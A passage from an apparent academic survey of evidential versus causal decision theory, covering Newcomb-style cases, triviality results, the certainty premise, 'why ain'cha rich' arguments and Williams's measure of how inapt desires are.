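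His argument considers what happens when the agent learns whether C is true. If it learns that C is true, the probability of C given A becomes 1, so by the equation the probability of "if A, then C" must also become 1. If it learns that C is false, both must become 0. But the agent's present credence in the conditional has to be the average of the credences it would have after the two pieces of news, weighted by how likely each one is. So

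P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C).

By the equation again, P(C | A) = P(C). The argument works for any A and C where A could be true with or without C. So A would be no evidence about C for any such pair, which is absurd.

In the late coin bet, let A be "the agent accepts" and let C be "the agent wins $5", which is true only in accept-heads. At the start, each of the four worlds has probability one quarter, so P(C | A) is one half and P(C) is one quarter. Lewis's argument would make them equal. The probability of "if the agent accepts, it wins $5" stops matching P(C | A) when the agent learns that it did not win $5. P(C | A) is then zero, but the conditional is still true in one of the three remaining worlds, so its probability is one third.

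Lewis's result concerns propositions, which are either true or false in each world, while Theorem 1 covers scores with any values. Letting conditionals be partly true therefore doesn't avoid the problem if their degrees of truth are fixed. Stalnaker and Jeffrey's random variables avoid both results only because their values change with the agent's credences. For example, when the agent learns that accept-tails is false, the value of "if the agent accepts, the coin lands heads" in the reject worlds rises from one half to 1.

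Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that Lewis's case against the equation relies on too strong a view of when a constraint on credences is a requirement of rationality, a view Lewis later gave up in other contexts. If the equation has to hold only for some credence functions, such as those of agents who have not yet learned anything relevant, then the indicative score can work for those agents. But EDT also has to advise agents who have learned something. The agent who knows that accept-tails is false still needs a value for accepting, and EDT's value is $5.

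An earlier proposal of Lewis's, from 1969, treats "C if A" as presupposing A, and measures the probability of a sentence by first conditionalising on what the sentence presupposes. The measure of "C if A" is then the probability of C given A. Daniel Nolan thinks this fails for the same reasons as other attempts, especially when one conditional contains another. Schwarz replies that the proposal is incomplete but that the triviality results don't affect it. Even if Schwarz is right, the proposal doesn't give EDT a score of the required kind, because conditionalising on the presupposition means using different weights for different acts, and the Expectation Condition requires the agent's present credences throughout.

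Williams says that the indicative score yields a different theory from Jeffrey's. He describes it as evidentially flavoured and calls it "non-causal conditional decision theory". If g is fixed, this theory has a credence-independent score, and it values accepting at $3 in the example where EDT values it at $5.

It can still agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem. If the probability of "if the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full" is 0.99, taking one box has an expected score of $990,000. But if Stalnaker's equation holds, the conditional is also true in 99 per cent of the worlds where the agent takes both boxes, weighted by credence. The opaque box is empty in 99 per cent of those worlds, so in at least 98 per cent of them, taking one box scores $1,000,000 although the box is empty. The world fixes the score, as Bacon asks, but the score isn't what the agent would have received by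 taking one box.

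## When the agent is certain which option is best

Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, hold that if options have objective values, an agent may always choose an option that it is certain has more objective value than any other. We can call this the *certainty premise*. They then argue that if options have objective values, EDT sometimes forbids such a choice. The conflict they argue for bears on what an agent should do, whereas a defender of EDT could treat Theorem 1 as only a fact about formulas.

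The certainty premise applies only when the agent is certain which option is best, so it allows the agent in Boxes like Miners, who isn't certain, to take the middle box. Even when the agent is certain, the premise only permits it to choose the best option and doesn't require it to.

### A free dollar

A small change to the earlier coin bet produces the conflict. A coin lies under a cover, and the agent receives $10 if it is heads up, whatever the agent does. The agent can also take a free dollar or leave it. The person who placed the coin predicted the agent's choice, and put it heads up if they expected the agent to leave the dollar and tails up otherwise. The agent thinks such predictions are 90 per cent reliable, whichever choice it makes.

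| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the dollar | 11 | 1 |
| Leave the dollar | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the objective value of an act is what the agent would receive by doing it, with the coin as it is. Taking the dollar is then better by $1 in all four worlds, and the agent can be certain of this without lifting the cover. But the evidential worths are

J(take) = 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = $2,

J(leave) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = $9.

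EDT therefore forbids taking the dollar, which the certainty premise permits.

### Three arguments for the conflict

The free dollar is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable* considers three arguments, from Newcomb's problem, "Expectationism" and "Newcombizability", and concludes that only the third succeeds and that the other two fail "for instructive reasons". The definitions above show where a defender of EDT could resist each of those two.

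The weak point in the argument from Newcomb's problem is its assumption about what objective value is. The free dollar shows only that EDT conflicts with the score that Stalnaker's CDT uses, and a defender of EDT can say that this is the wrong score. Spencer and Wells report that Ahmed suggested a replacement to them, which they call *e-actual value*. A state is evidentially independent if the agent's credence in it is the same given each option. The finest such states divide up the worlds, and the e-actual value of an option is the evidential worth it would have for an agent who learned which of these states was true.

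In the free dollar case, whether the prediction was correct is evidentially independent of the choice, because the agent is 90 per cent confident that it was correct whether they take the dollar or leave it. If the prediction was correct, taking the dollar has an e-actual value of 1 and leaving it has an e-actual value of 10. The agent is therefore no longer certain that taking the dollar is best, and the conflict disappears.

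It disappears in every other case too. Write T for the evidentially independent states. Since P(T | A) = P(T), we have

J(A) = Σ P(T | A) × J(A given T) = Σ P(T) × J(A given T),

where J(A given T) is the e-actual value of A when T is true. So J(A) is the expectation of A's e-actual value under the agent's present credences, and an agent who is certain that A has the most e-actual value will find that A has the highest evidential worth as well.

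This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the score depends on which states are independent, and that depends on the agent's credences. The definition also assumes that there is only one finest way to divide the worlds. In the early coin bet, with credence 1/4 in each world, there are two. We can group the worlds by how the coin landed or by whether the choice "matches" the coin, where accept-heads and reject-tails are the matches. Both groupings are independent of the choice, and neither can be divided further without losing that independence. In the reject-tails world, accepting scores −1 on the first grouping and 5 on the second.

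Spencer and Wells object that e-actual value gives the wrong answers about what is objectively best. Suppose the agent in Boxes like Miners trusts its intuition slightly, so that choosing the left-hand box is weak evidence that the $10 is there. The location of the $10 is then no longer independent of the choice, and the middle box has the most e-actual value even though the $10 is in the right-hand box. But the agent's slight trust in its intuition should not change which box is objectively best.

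The other failed argument starts from Expectationism, the claim that an act is choice-worthy to the extent that the agent expects it to have objective value. Expectationism and Theorem 1 together don't rule out EDT, though they seem to, because J(A) is an expectation of actual value, conditional on A. EDT therefore satisfies Expectationism if conditional expectations are allowed. If Expectationism requires unconditional ones, a defender of EDT has no reason to accept it, since whether to conditionalise on the act is what defenders of the two theories disagree about.

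The certainty premise does not settle this point, because an agent who is certain that taking the dollar is best remains certain of it conditional on either taking the dollar or leaving it.

### Newcombising a different score

The argument from Newcombizability is meant to cover objective value, whatever that turns out to be. Here, a score is *Newcombisable* if an agent could be certain that one option uniquely maximises it while EDT forbids that option. The money in the boxes is Newcombisable, but a defender of EDT needs to know whether there is a better score that isn't.

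The earlier score based on the predictor's accuracy gives each act, in each world, the payoff it would yield if the prediction were as accurate as it is in that world, whether correct or wrong. If this score is applied to everyone, whatever they believe, it is credence-independent.

We can Newcombise it with two boxes. If the predictor predicted that the agent would take the left box, the left box holds $11 and the right box is empty. If the predictor predicted the right box, the left box holds $1 and the right box holds $10. Arranging the payoffs by accuracy gives the same numbers as the free dollar:

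| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | 11 | 1 |
| Take the right box | 10 | 0 |

Whether or not the prediction is correct, the left box scores $1 more, so the agent is certain that it is the best option by this score. Now suppose the agent knows that this predictor almost always predicts "right". Its credence that the prediction was "right" is 0.99, whatever it chooses. Taking the left box is then strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, and

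J(left) = 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = $1.10,

J(right) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = $9.90.

EDT and CDT both forbid taking the left box, and nearly anyone would agree, since the left box almost certainly holds $1 and the right box $10. In this case the score looks mistaken, not EDT. But a defender of EDT can't both use accuracy as the measure of objective value and keep the certainty premise.

The same construction works for other scores. An agent has two options, A and B, and divides its credence between two worlds. In the first world, the agent does A, which is the best option there, but things go badly. In the second, the agent does B and things go well, although A would have been better still. The agent is therefore certain that A has the highest score. But J(A) is the utility of the first world and J(B) is the utility of the second, which is higher, so EDT forbids A.

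To avoid this, a score would have to make such a pair of worlds impossible. Someone who chose the best available option could then never fare worse than they would have by choosing a less than optimal option in luckier circumstances. It is hard to see how a measure of how good options are could guarantee that, since the best option in a bad situation can be worse than a small mistake in a good one.

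A score can avoid this problem if it changes with the agent's beliefs. For example, the constant score gives each act its evidential worth, J, in every world. An agent who is certain that A scores highest is then certain only that J(A) is highest, so EDT permits A.

### A forbidden choice and a missing formula

Bacon's theorem applies even to cases where EDT makes no objectionable prohibitions, such as the late coin bet. In that bet, EDT never forbids an option that the agent is certain is best, whatever score we give to accepting in the reject world. An agent who gives accepting some credence and is certain that it is best must be certain that she will not end up in accept-tails. J(accept) is then $5, and EDT recommends accepting. An agent who is certain that rejecting is best must give accept-heads no credence. J(accept) is then −$1, if it is defined at all, so EDT does not forbid rejecting.

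EDT can forbid the best option only if the agent treats at least one act as evidence about that act's own value. Suppose an act's score equals utility wherever the agent does that act, and no act is evidence about its own score. Then J is the expected score, as it was for agents who thought the choice and the coin were independent, so the act that the agent is certain is best has the highest J. In the free dollar case, taking the dollar is evidence that the coin shows tails, which lowers the expected score of taking it to $2.

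Theorem 1 compares different credence functions and assumes nothing about what is rational. The conflict Ahmed and Spencer describe can arise for a single agent, but it depends on the certainty premise, a claim about rational choice that someone could deny.

The two results are still connected, because a theory that ranks acts by the expectation of a score always satisfies the certainty premise for that score. A quantity that is certain to be larger has a larger expectation. So Stalnaker's CDT satisfies the premise for its own score, and the expectation of a Newcombisable score can't always equal J.

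Ahmed and Spencer disagree about how to respond to their conclusion. One is inclined to deny that options have objective values, and the other is inclined to reject EDT. They don't say in the abstract who holds which view. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed writes that EDT "gets choice right". In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer assigns actual values to options and rejects EDT because he thinks taking both boxes is required in Newcomb's problem.

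### Knowing how good each option is

An agent can be certain which option is best without knowing how good any of them is. Schwarz shows in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* that this difference matters. Objective consequentialism is the moral view that an agent ought to do whatever would have the best outcome given all the facts, including those nobody knows. Schwarz observes that people always state this view with "would". They don't say that an agent ought to do whatever *will* have the best outcome *if* the agent does it, because indicative conditionals depend on someone's information, and the objective "ought" isn't supposed to.

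This suggests that objective consequentialism fits better with CDT than with EDT. To find a conflict, Schwarz first considers an agent who values outcomes exactly as the moral theory does and knows what would result from each option. It should be rational for this agent to do exactly what it objectively ought to do. But EDT gives the same verdict, since, as Lewis had pointed out, an act's evidential and causal values are plausibly the same given any one dependency hypothesis.

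This is why Lewis's formula reduced to J for agents who were certain that the coin in the late coin bet was fair. In the free dollar case, the agent learns which hypothesis is true by lifting the cover. Taking the dollar is then worth $11 if the coin shows heads and $1 if it shows tails, while leaving it is worth $10 or nothing, respectively. EDT therefore recommends taking the dollar whichever side the agent sees, but recommends leaving it while the coin is covered.

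Schwarz finds the conflict in a Newcomb problem where the outcomes differ in moral value instead of dollars. The agent doesn't know whether the opaque box is full, but knows that taking both boxes would have the better outcome either way. So it knows that it objectively ought to take both, but according to EDT, doing so would be irrational. Schwarz grants that this isn't a logical contradiction, but he finds it unappealing that a morally perfect agent could be irrational for doing what it knows it morally ought to do. He adds that the argument applies to any decision theory that recommends taking one box. It also extends beyond consequentialism, since almost any sensible moral theory can be restated as a ranking of outcomes.

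A defender of EDT can reply that the objective "ought" is an ideal for agents with full information, and that an agent without it shouldn't try to guess what the ideal would recommend. Boxes like Miners gives this reply some support, because the agent rightly takes a box that it knows an informed agent would avoid. But that agent doesn't know which box an informed agent would take, whereas the agent in Schwarz's case does.

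### Certainty and knowledge

The certainty premise is more secure than principles about knowledge, although those would apply more often, since people are rarely certain of anything. One such principle is that an agent may always knowingly choose its best option, which Spencer (2023) calls a platitude in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*

Spencer and Wells describe a case with four boxes. The two middle boxes hold $9 each. A reliable predictor has put $10 in one of the outside boxes, on the opposite side from the box it expects the agent to choose, and left the other outside box empty. The agent believes that it will take the middle-left box, so it believes that the $10 is in the outside-right box. If the predictor is reliable enough and the belief is true, the agent presumably knows that the outside-right box is best. But choosing that box would be evidence that the $10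 was on the left. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should take one of the $9 boxes. They hold that an agent must choose the option with the most actual value only if it can know which option that is, and could still know this on the supposition that it chooses that option.

If the agent is certain that A is best, and gives some credence to choosing A, it remains certain that A is best conditional on choosing A, because conditionalising never lowers a probability of 1. Knowledge that A is best can be lost when the agent conditionalises on choosing A, because knowledge is compatible with a small probability of error.

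That small probability can also set knowledge against CDT. In an example from Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Casey chooses between two envelopes, c and d. His fairy godmother put $1 in c if she predicted that he would take c, and a much larger sum in d if she predicted that he would take d. The other envelope is empty. Let the larger sum be $100. Casey is certain that she predicted correctly, and he is 99 per cent confident that he will take c. If he does take c and his evidence is good enough, Gallow argues, he can know that he will take it. He can then deduce that c holds $1 and d holds nothing, so he knows that c is better. Yet

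S(c) = 0.99 × 1 = $0.99,

S(d) = 0.01 × 100 = $1,

and CDT forbids c. Gallow concludes that CDT violates the supposed platitude too, and that we should give it up. It can be rational to buy insurance, he notes, even for someone who knows that they won't need it, if the remaining risk is serious enough.

Casey's case is not a counterexample to the certainty premise. He isn't certain that c is better, because he has a credence of 0.01 in a world where d holds $100. If he became certain, S(d) would fall to zero and CDT would recommend c. So a defender of EDT can't dismiss the certainty premise by pointing out that everyone violates the corresponding principle about knowledge.

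### The Frustrater

One might also reverse the certainty premise and say that an agent may never choose an option it is certain is *not* the best. Boxes like Miners counts against this principle, but CDT recommends the right box there. In Spencer and Wells's *Frustrater*, CDT never recommends the option that they and many others consider rational.

The agent can take box A, box B or an envelope. The envelope holds $40, and a reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If it expected the agent to take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Either way, at least one box holds $50 or more, so the agent is certain that the envelope doesn't have the greatest actual value.

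For simplicity, suppose that the predictor is perfect. Each box's evidential worth is then $0 and the envelope's is $40, so EDT recommends the envelope. The envelope's causal worth is also $40. But the causal worths of the two boxes add up to $100 whatever the agent believes, so at least one is $50 or more. CDT therefore always recommends a box, even though an agent who takes a box can expect to find it empty.

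Spencer reports a strong intuition that the agent must take the envelope. If he is right, a theory can have a score and still give bad advice. Stalnaker's CDT ranks the options by the expectation of a score, and that score seems correct, since a box with $100 in it is the best thing to take. On this view, the mistake lies in the step from the expected score to the choice.

The Frustrater also shows a limit of the certainty premise. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take box A and that the predictor is perfect. It is then certain that box B holds $100, so the premise permits taking B, even though anyone who takes B finds nothing. J(B) is undefined here, because the agent gives no credence to taking B. We could restrict the premise to options that the agent gives some credence to choosing. Ahmed and Spencer's conflict would remain, because the agent with the free dollar can give some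 credence to both options.

EDT handles the Frustrater well, and CDT handles Newcomb's problem well, at least in the view of those who would take both boxes. One proposed compromise is that a rational option must maximise some weighted average of evidential and causal worth, αJ + (1 − α)S. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer test this proposal by combining the two problems. The boxes now share $200 instead of $100, and the agent has the further option of paying $20 for the envelope. If a second predictor expected the agent to pay, it added $40 to the envelope and to each box.

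Borchert and Spencer argue that someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the envelope in the Frustrater, should take the envelope here without paying. With perfect predictors, J is $0 for each box, $40 for taking the envelope and $60 for paying for it. The causal worth of taking the envelope is $20 more than that of paying, but at least $60 less than that of one of the boxes. The envelope does at least as well as paying only if α is at most 0.5, and at least as well as each box only if α is at least 0.6, so no weighting satisfies both conditions.

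Such a compromise would not have had a credence-independent score either, unless it gave J no weight. If αJ + (1 − α)S were the expectation of a credence-independent score, we could subtract (1 − α) times CDT's score and divide by α. The result would be a credence-independent score with J as its expectation, which Theorem 1 rules out.

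## Whether average winnings can serve as the score

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with about a million dollars on average, and people who take both leave with far less. A defender of EDT can propose these averages as the score, since they don't depend on anyone's beliefs and EDT recommends the act with the higher average.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

This defence belongs to an older argument for taking one box. Lewis named it in 1981 after the taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, discusses the version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012. It runs roughly as follows:

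1. In Newcomb problems, taking one box has a higher average return than taking both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore, taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore, CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational, because everyone knows that it will do better on average. Both sides accept the first two steps, which follow from the description of the predictor, but they disagree about whether a rational agent should aim for a higher average return in this sense.

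### What the average measures

Suppose 1,000 people face the problem, and half choose each option. Of the 500 who take one box, 495 find $1,000,000 and 5 find nothing, so they average $990,000. Of the 500 who take both, 495 get $1,000 and 5 get $1,001,000, so they average $11,000. These averages are the evidential worths from before.

The match is no accident. Let F(w) be the fraction of people whose situation and choice are as in w. To find the average winnings of the people who choose A, we weight each payoff by the fraction *of those people* who receive it:

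average winnings of A = Σ F(w | A) × u(w).

This is the formula for J(A) with frequencies in place of credences, so it fails the mixture test for the same reason. If accepting the late coin bet earns $5 on average in one town and −$1 in another, the average for the two towns together gives more weight to the town where more people accepted, even if the towns have equal populations.

The average also doesn't measure how good accepting would have been for someone who declined. Her neighbours may have earned $5 by accepting, but that has nothing to do with how her own coin would have landed. Shrinking the group to her alone doesn't help, because a score has to give both acts a value in her world. The average for declining would then be her own payoff, but accepting would have no average because nobody in the group accepted.

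We also cannot assign the group's average of $990,000 to each member, because someone who takes one box and finds it empty has gained nothing.

We can also take a different average over the same 1,000 people. The opaque box is full for 500 of them (the 495 one-boxers who got the million and the 5 two-boxers who got $1,001,000). If we work out what each person would have received by taking one box, whatever they actually chose, the average is $500,000. The same calculation for taking both boxes gives $501,000. These are the causal worths for an agent who is 50 per cent confident that the opaque box is full.

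The evidentialist compares average winnings between two different groups of people, while the causalist compares the average winnings from two acts across the same group. The evidentialist's averages use only money that people actually received, which might be a reason to prefer them. But in Newcomb's problem the causalist's averages are just as easy to check, since anyone can open the boxes afterwards and count the money.

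### Opportunities and choices

Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the argument begs the question if it relies on the premise that a choice is rational exactly when it maximises expected return. In the sense that favours taking one box, an option's expected return is its evidential expected value, so the premise assumes EDT.

He thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than people who follow CDT. The proposed explanation is that EDT's advice is rational and CDT's is not.

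Wells rejects that explanation by comparing Newcomb's problem with a case he calls *Bluecomb*. The boxes are the same, but the person who fills the opaque box looks only at eye colour, and puts $1,000,000 in it for people who seem to have blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people also tend to take one box. One-boxers will then be much richer than two-boxers because of their eye colour, despite their choice. Similarly, the predictor in Newcomb's problem might use a brain scan to look for a property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers' wealth would then reflect the opportunities the predictor gives to people with that property.

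An evidentialist can answer that Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem because people know the colour of their own eyes. Their choice therefore gives them no further evidence about the box, and EDT tells them to take both boxes. We should compare blue-eyed people with each other, and among them the two-boxers do better. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has no such information to sort people by.

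A causalist will want to sort people by what is in the box. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) explains that causalists do better than evidentialists among people who walk into a room with the million, and also among people who walk into a room without it. The evidentialist sorts people only by what the agent already knows, and then compares those who choose differently. This rule is coherent, but it gives J again, so it provides no independent reason to maximise J.

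### A game that is fair to everyone

Wells thinks that winnings are sometimes relevant. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and people can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while buyers lose $2,000. Everyone had the same chance of a cheque, so the buyers do worse on average only because they chose to pay.

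He then adds a predictor and a light to this game. The coin still determines what is in the box. Afterwards the predictor predicts whether the agent will buy the box, and sets the light:

| | Predictor expects "free" | Predictor expects "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | A second coin decides |
| Invoice in the box | A second coin decides | Light off |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look. Eva follows EDT and Casey follows CDT. To keep the numbers simple, we assume both believe that the predictor is perfect.

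If Eva sees that the light is on, buying the box would be evidence that the predictor expected her to buy it. In that column, the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque, so buying is worth $3,000. Taking it for free would be evidence for the other column, where the cheque is now twice as likely as the invoice. That is worth

(2/3) × 6,000 − (1/3) × 4,000 ≈ $2,667,

so she buys. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain invoice, worth −$4,000. Buying it is worth

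(1/3) × 3,000 − (2/3) × 7,000 ≈ −$3,667,

so she buys again. Wells shows that she would also buy in both cases if the predictor were 99 per cent reliable.

Before looking, however, Eva hopes to take the box for free, since that is worth $1,000 to her and buying is worth −$2,000. She knows that she will buy if she looks. So she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. Casey looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. The contents of the box depended on a fair coin for both of them, so Wells concludes that the best explanation of Casey's success is that CDT gives better advice, and he rejects EDT on this basis.

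One reply is that Eva merely lacks a useful ability. If she could commit herself in advance to taking the box for free without paying the fee, EDT would tell her to do so, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells answers that Casey can't commit herself either, so this inability can't explain why Eva does worse.

Ahmed's 2020 reply is stronger. As Weatherson reports it, Eva and Casey are not in equivalent situations at the first stage, because each knows which theory she will follow at the second. Isaacs and Levinstein make the same objection, saying that the two agents don't really face the same decision problem. The objection has some force, because a follower of CDT who expected to switch to EDT before the second stage would also pay the fee. After paying, Eva takes the box for free, as CDT recommends. CDT therefore allows every choice she makes, given her beliefs, and her whole loss comes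 from what she would have done if she had looked.

But Weatherson points out that this reply also threatens the original argument. In Newcomb's problem, Eva expects the opaque box to be full and Casey expects it to be empty, because each knows what she is going to do. If such a difference makes comparing winnings unfair, evidentialists can't cite their winnings in Newcomb's problem either.

### Losing on heads because of a choice on tails

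Weatherson offers another case, in which the two agents have the same beliefs when they make the choice that separates them. A chooser sees how a fair coin landed and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon hears the word, but has not seen the coin, and guesses how it landed. The chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Coin and word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
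| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess correctly. Before the game, it made a very reliable prediction of what the chooser would say on heads and on tails. If the demon learns nothing about the coin from the chooser's word, or did not predict that word, it guesses at random.

On heads, everyone should say "Up", because the worst result of "Up" is 40 and the best result of "Down" is 0. The demon knows this. On tails, the chooser's expected payoff depends on what the demon predicted for tails:

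| | Demon predicted "Up" | Demon predicted "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "Down" | 22 | 44 |

If the demon predicted "Up", for example, it must guess at random, so saying "Up" is worth the average of 40 and 28. If the demon predicted "Down" and the chooser says "Up", it wrongly infers that the coin landed heads, and the chooser gets 40.

EDT in effect assumes that the demon predicted correctly, so it compares 44 for "Down" with 34 for "Up" and recommends "Down". Weatherson contrasts EDT with a version of CDT that Gallow defends. That theory recommends "Up", because saying "Up" is better by 12 if the demon predicted "Up" and worse by only 4 if the demon predicted "Down".

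| | Average on heads | Average on tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Follower of Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

The follower of EDT says different words on heads and tails, so the demon always knows how the coin landed. The follower of Gallow's theory always says "Up", so the demon has to guess, and the follower wins 400 on about half of the tosses that land heads.

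Gallow's theory differs from maximising S. With the numbers for tails, S is higher for "Up" only if the chooser's credence that the demon predicted "Up" is above one quarter. A follower of Stalnaker's theory who is confident that they will say "Down" will therefore say it, and earn no more than the follower of EDT. Weatherson stresses that CDT is now a family of theories, which give different verdicts in cases like this.

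The evidentialist's best answer is that EDT does better on tails, the only case where the two theories disagree. Among people who see tails, those who say "Down" average 44 and those who say "Up" average 34. The loss occurs on heads, where both theories recommend the same word. Ahmed and Price's first premise is about the returns to *options*, and it doesn't require us to add up everything a follower of EDT earns in a game.

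This answer saves the premise, but the taunt was that followers of EDT are rich, and in this game they foreseeably are not. If we may compare only people who choose differently in the same evidential situation, we are again comparing values of J.

Weatherson objects to using winnings to choose between EDT and Gallow's theory. He doesn't claim to have refuted EDT or vindicated Gallow's theory, whose followers earn less than EDT's in Newcomb's problem. He shows how arbitrary the comparison can be by replacing the payoff of 400 with x. As long as x is positive, neither theory's recommendations change, and x has no bearing on what to say on tails. But a follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x)/4, which is less than the EDT follower's 42 if x is below 60. Which theory's followers earn more therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant to the choice the theories disagree about.

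### Paying for better news

Both of these cases involve predictors, and both depend on what an agent does at more than one point. Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case where EDT's advice would look foolish without either complication. (Their title recalls the charge that EDT behaves like an ostrich, which prefers not to know.)

Kidnappers have flipped a fair coin. They will release John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he finds out, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each round he sees a light. The light is red with probability 0.1 if the coin landed heads and 0.9 if it landed tails, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it is red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

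Paying can't affect the coin, but it lowers John's credence that he will be tortured. If he doesn't pay, that credence is 0.9. If he pays, the light might be red only because this is the second round and he rigged it in the first, so red is weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the brightness of the light varies between rounds, his credence if he pays is about 0.867. John cares much more about torture than about a dollar, so EDT recommends paying.

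Isaacs and Levinstein argue that this turns the taunt against EDT, because payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers and have also lost money. Replacing "taking one box" with "not paying" in Ahmed and Price's argument makes it an argument against EDT.

The figure of 0.867 is still a frequency, namely the share of red lights that are followed by torture when every prisoner pays. Imagine 2,000 prisoners who all pay, half of them with coins that landed tails. On average, the 1,000 who will be tortured see 1,890 red lights, and the other 1,000 see 290. So torture follows 1,890 of the 2,180 red lights, or 86.7 per cent. If none of them pays, it follows 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90 per cent. Paying adds red lights, but the kidnappers torture 1,000 people either way. The defence began with how much *people* win, which J doesn't measure in this case, though an evidentialist could insist on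 counting red lights instead.

Evidentialists have better ways to resist. One is to adopt the view, held by some philosophers, that learning "I see red now" should affect John's credence about the coin only as much as learning "I see red at least once". His credence in torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that most philosophers reject this view, and that the view makes no difference when the brightness varies, because John then never has the same experience twice.

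An evidentialist could also respond by adding a *ratifiability* requirement, which says that a choice must still look best on the supposition that one has made it. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this would plausibly change the verdict. They distrust the requirement because it sometimes forbids every option, and their target is EDT without it. An evidentialist who adopts it no longer recommends simply maximising J.

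### Measures of success

An evidentialist might concede these cases but say that EDT still earns more in the cases that matter. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) denies that evidentialists' winnings in Newcomb problems vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise. One could simulate followers of each theory and compare their winnings, but the result would depend on how often they met Newcomb's predictor and Weatherson's demon.

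No theory can avoid this by winning the most in every case. Suppose an agent must choose between a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that is empty if a given theory recommends taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. Whichever box the theory recommends, anyone who takes the other one gets $1,000 more. The case is contrived, but everyone who faces it is offered the same boxes, so the theory's followers can't blame their lower winnings on worse opportunities.

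In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld writes that there is no agreed measure of whether one decision theory does better than another, even in a single problem. He suspects that finding one would be as hard as settling on a decision theory, because it is fairly easy to match plausible measures with plausible theories. For example, with the 1,000 people in Newcomb's problem, averaging over those who chose a given act matches EDT, while averaging over everyone matches CDT.

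Isaacs and Levinstein largely agree, since they say that any sensible theory is optimal by its own standard. They therefore try to make EDT's standard look foolish instead of claiming that its followers are poor. Counting prisoners is as neutral a measure as these cases provide, but even that assumes we should count people and not occasions.

The two averages agree in Wells's first game with the cheque and the invoice, where choosing to buy the box is no evidence about what it holds. But J and S agree there too, so that game can't help anyone choose between J and S.

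## Whether lacking a score is a defect

Average winnings don't give EDT a score, and Theorem 1 rules out every other score that ignores the agent's beliefs. A defender of EDT can still ask why a decision theory needs one. Bacon answers with a gambling principle older than decision theory, and Williams answers with an argument about how far desires fall from their target.

### The founding principle

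In 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes when a game stops early. Suppose two players have staked 32 coins each, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and they stop when one leads by two rounds to one. If they played another round, the leader would have an even chance of winning all 64 coins. If the leader lost that round, the players would be level, and the leader's fair share would be 32. Pascal awarded the leader the average, 48 coins.

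Bacon appeals to the principle behind expected-value calculations, that the worth of a prospect is proportional to the probability of the good it offers. If the good an act offers is its actual value, the act's worth should be its expected actual value. The number EDT assigns to an act isn't the expectation of any actual value, so Bacon concludes that EDT has abandoned the principle.

Bacon grants that one can doubt the principle. An evidentialist can also claim to follow it, because J(A) multiplies each utility by a probability. If the agent's credence in a good outcome given A doubles, so does the amount that outcome adds to J(A). We can't use the interrupted game to decide whether credences should be conditional on the act, because a player who accepts 48 coins learns nothing about who would have won the next round. J and S also agree in ordinary games of chance, since betting on a die,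 for example, is no evidence about how it will land.

EDT's weights are also less arbitrary than maximin's, because they are the credences the agent would have if it learned that it was doing the act. The founding principle, like Expectationism, counts against EDT only if it requires unconditional credences. A better argument against EDT would not start from expectations.

### How far desires are from actual values

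Williams gives an argument of this kind, which he models on one about belief. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. We can measure the inaccuracy of a credence by its squared distance from the truth value. If it rains, the total inaccuracy is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.52, and it is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a total inaccuracy of 0.5 either way. This person could have been more accurate whatever the weather, which seems to be a fault in the credences themselves.

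Williams measures desires in the same way, with actual value in place of truth. Let d(A) be the strength of the agent's desire for A. The *inaptness* of this desire in world w is

(d(A) − v_A(w))²,

where v_A(w) is the score from Stalnaker's CDT. The inaptness of all the agent's desires together is the sum of these numbers. One set of desires *dominates* another if it is less inapt in every world.

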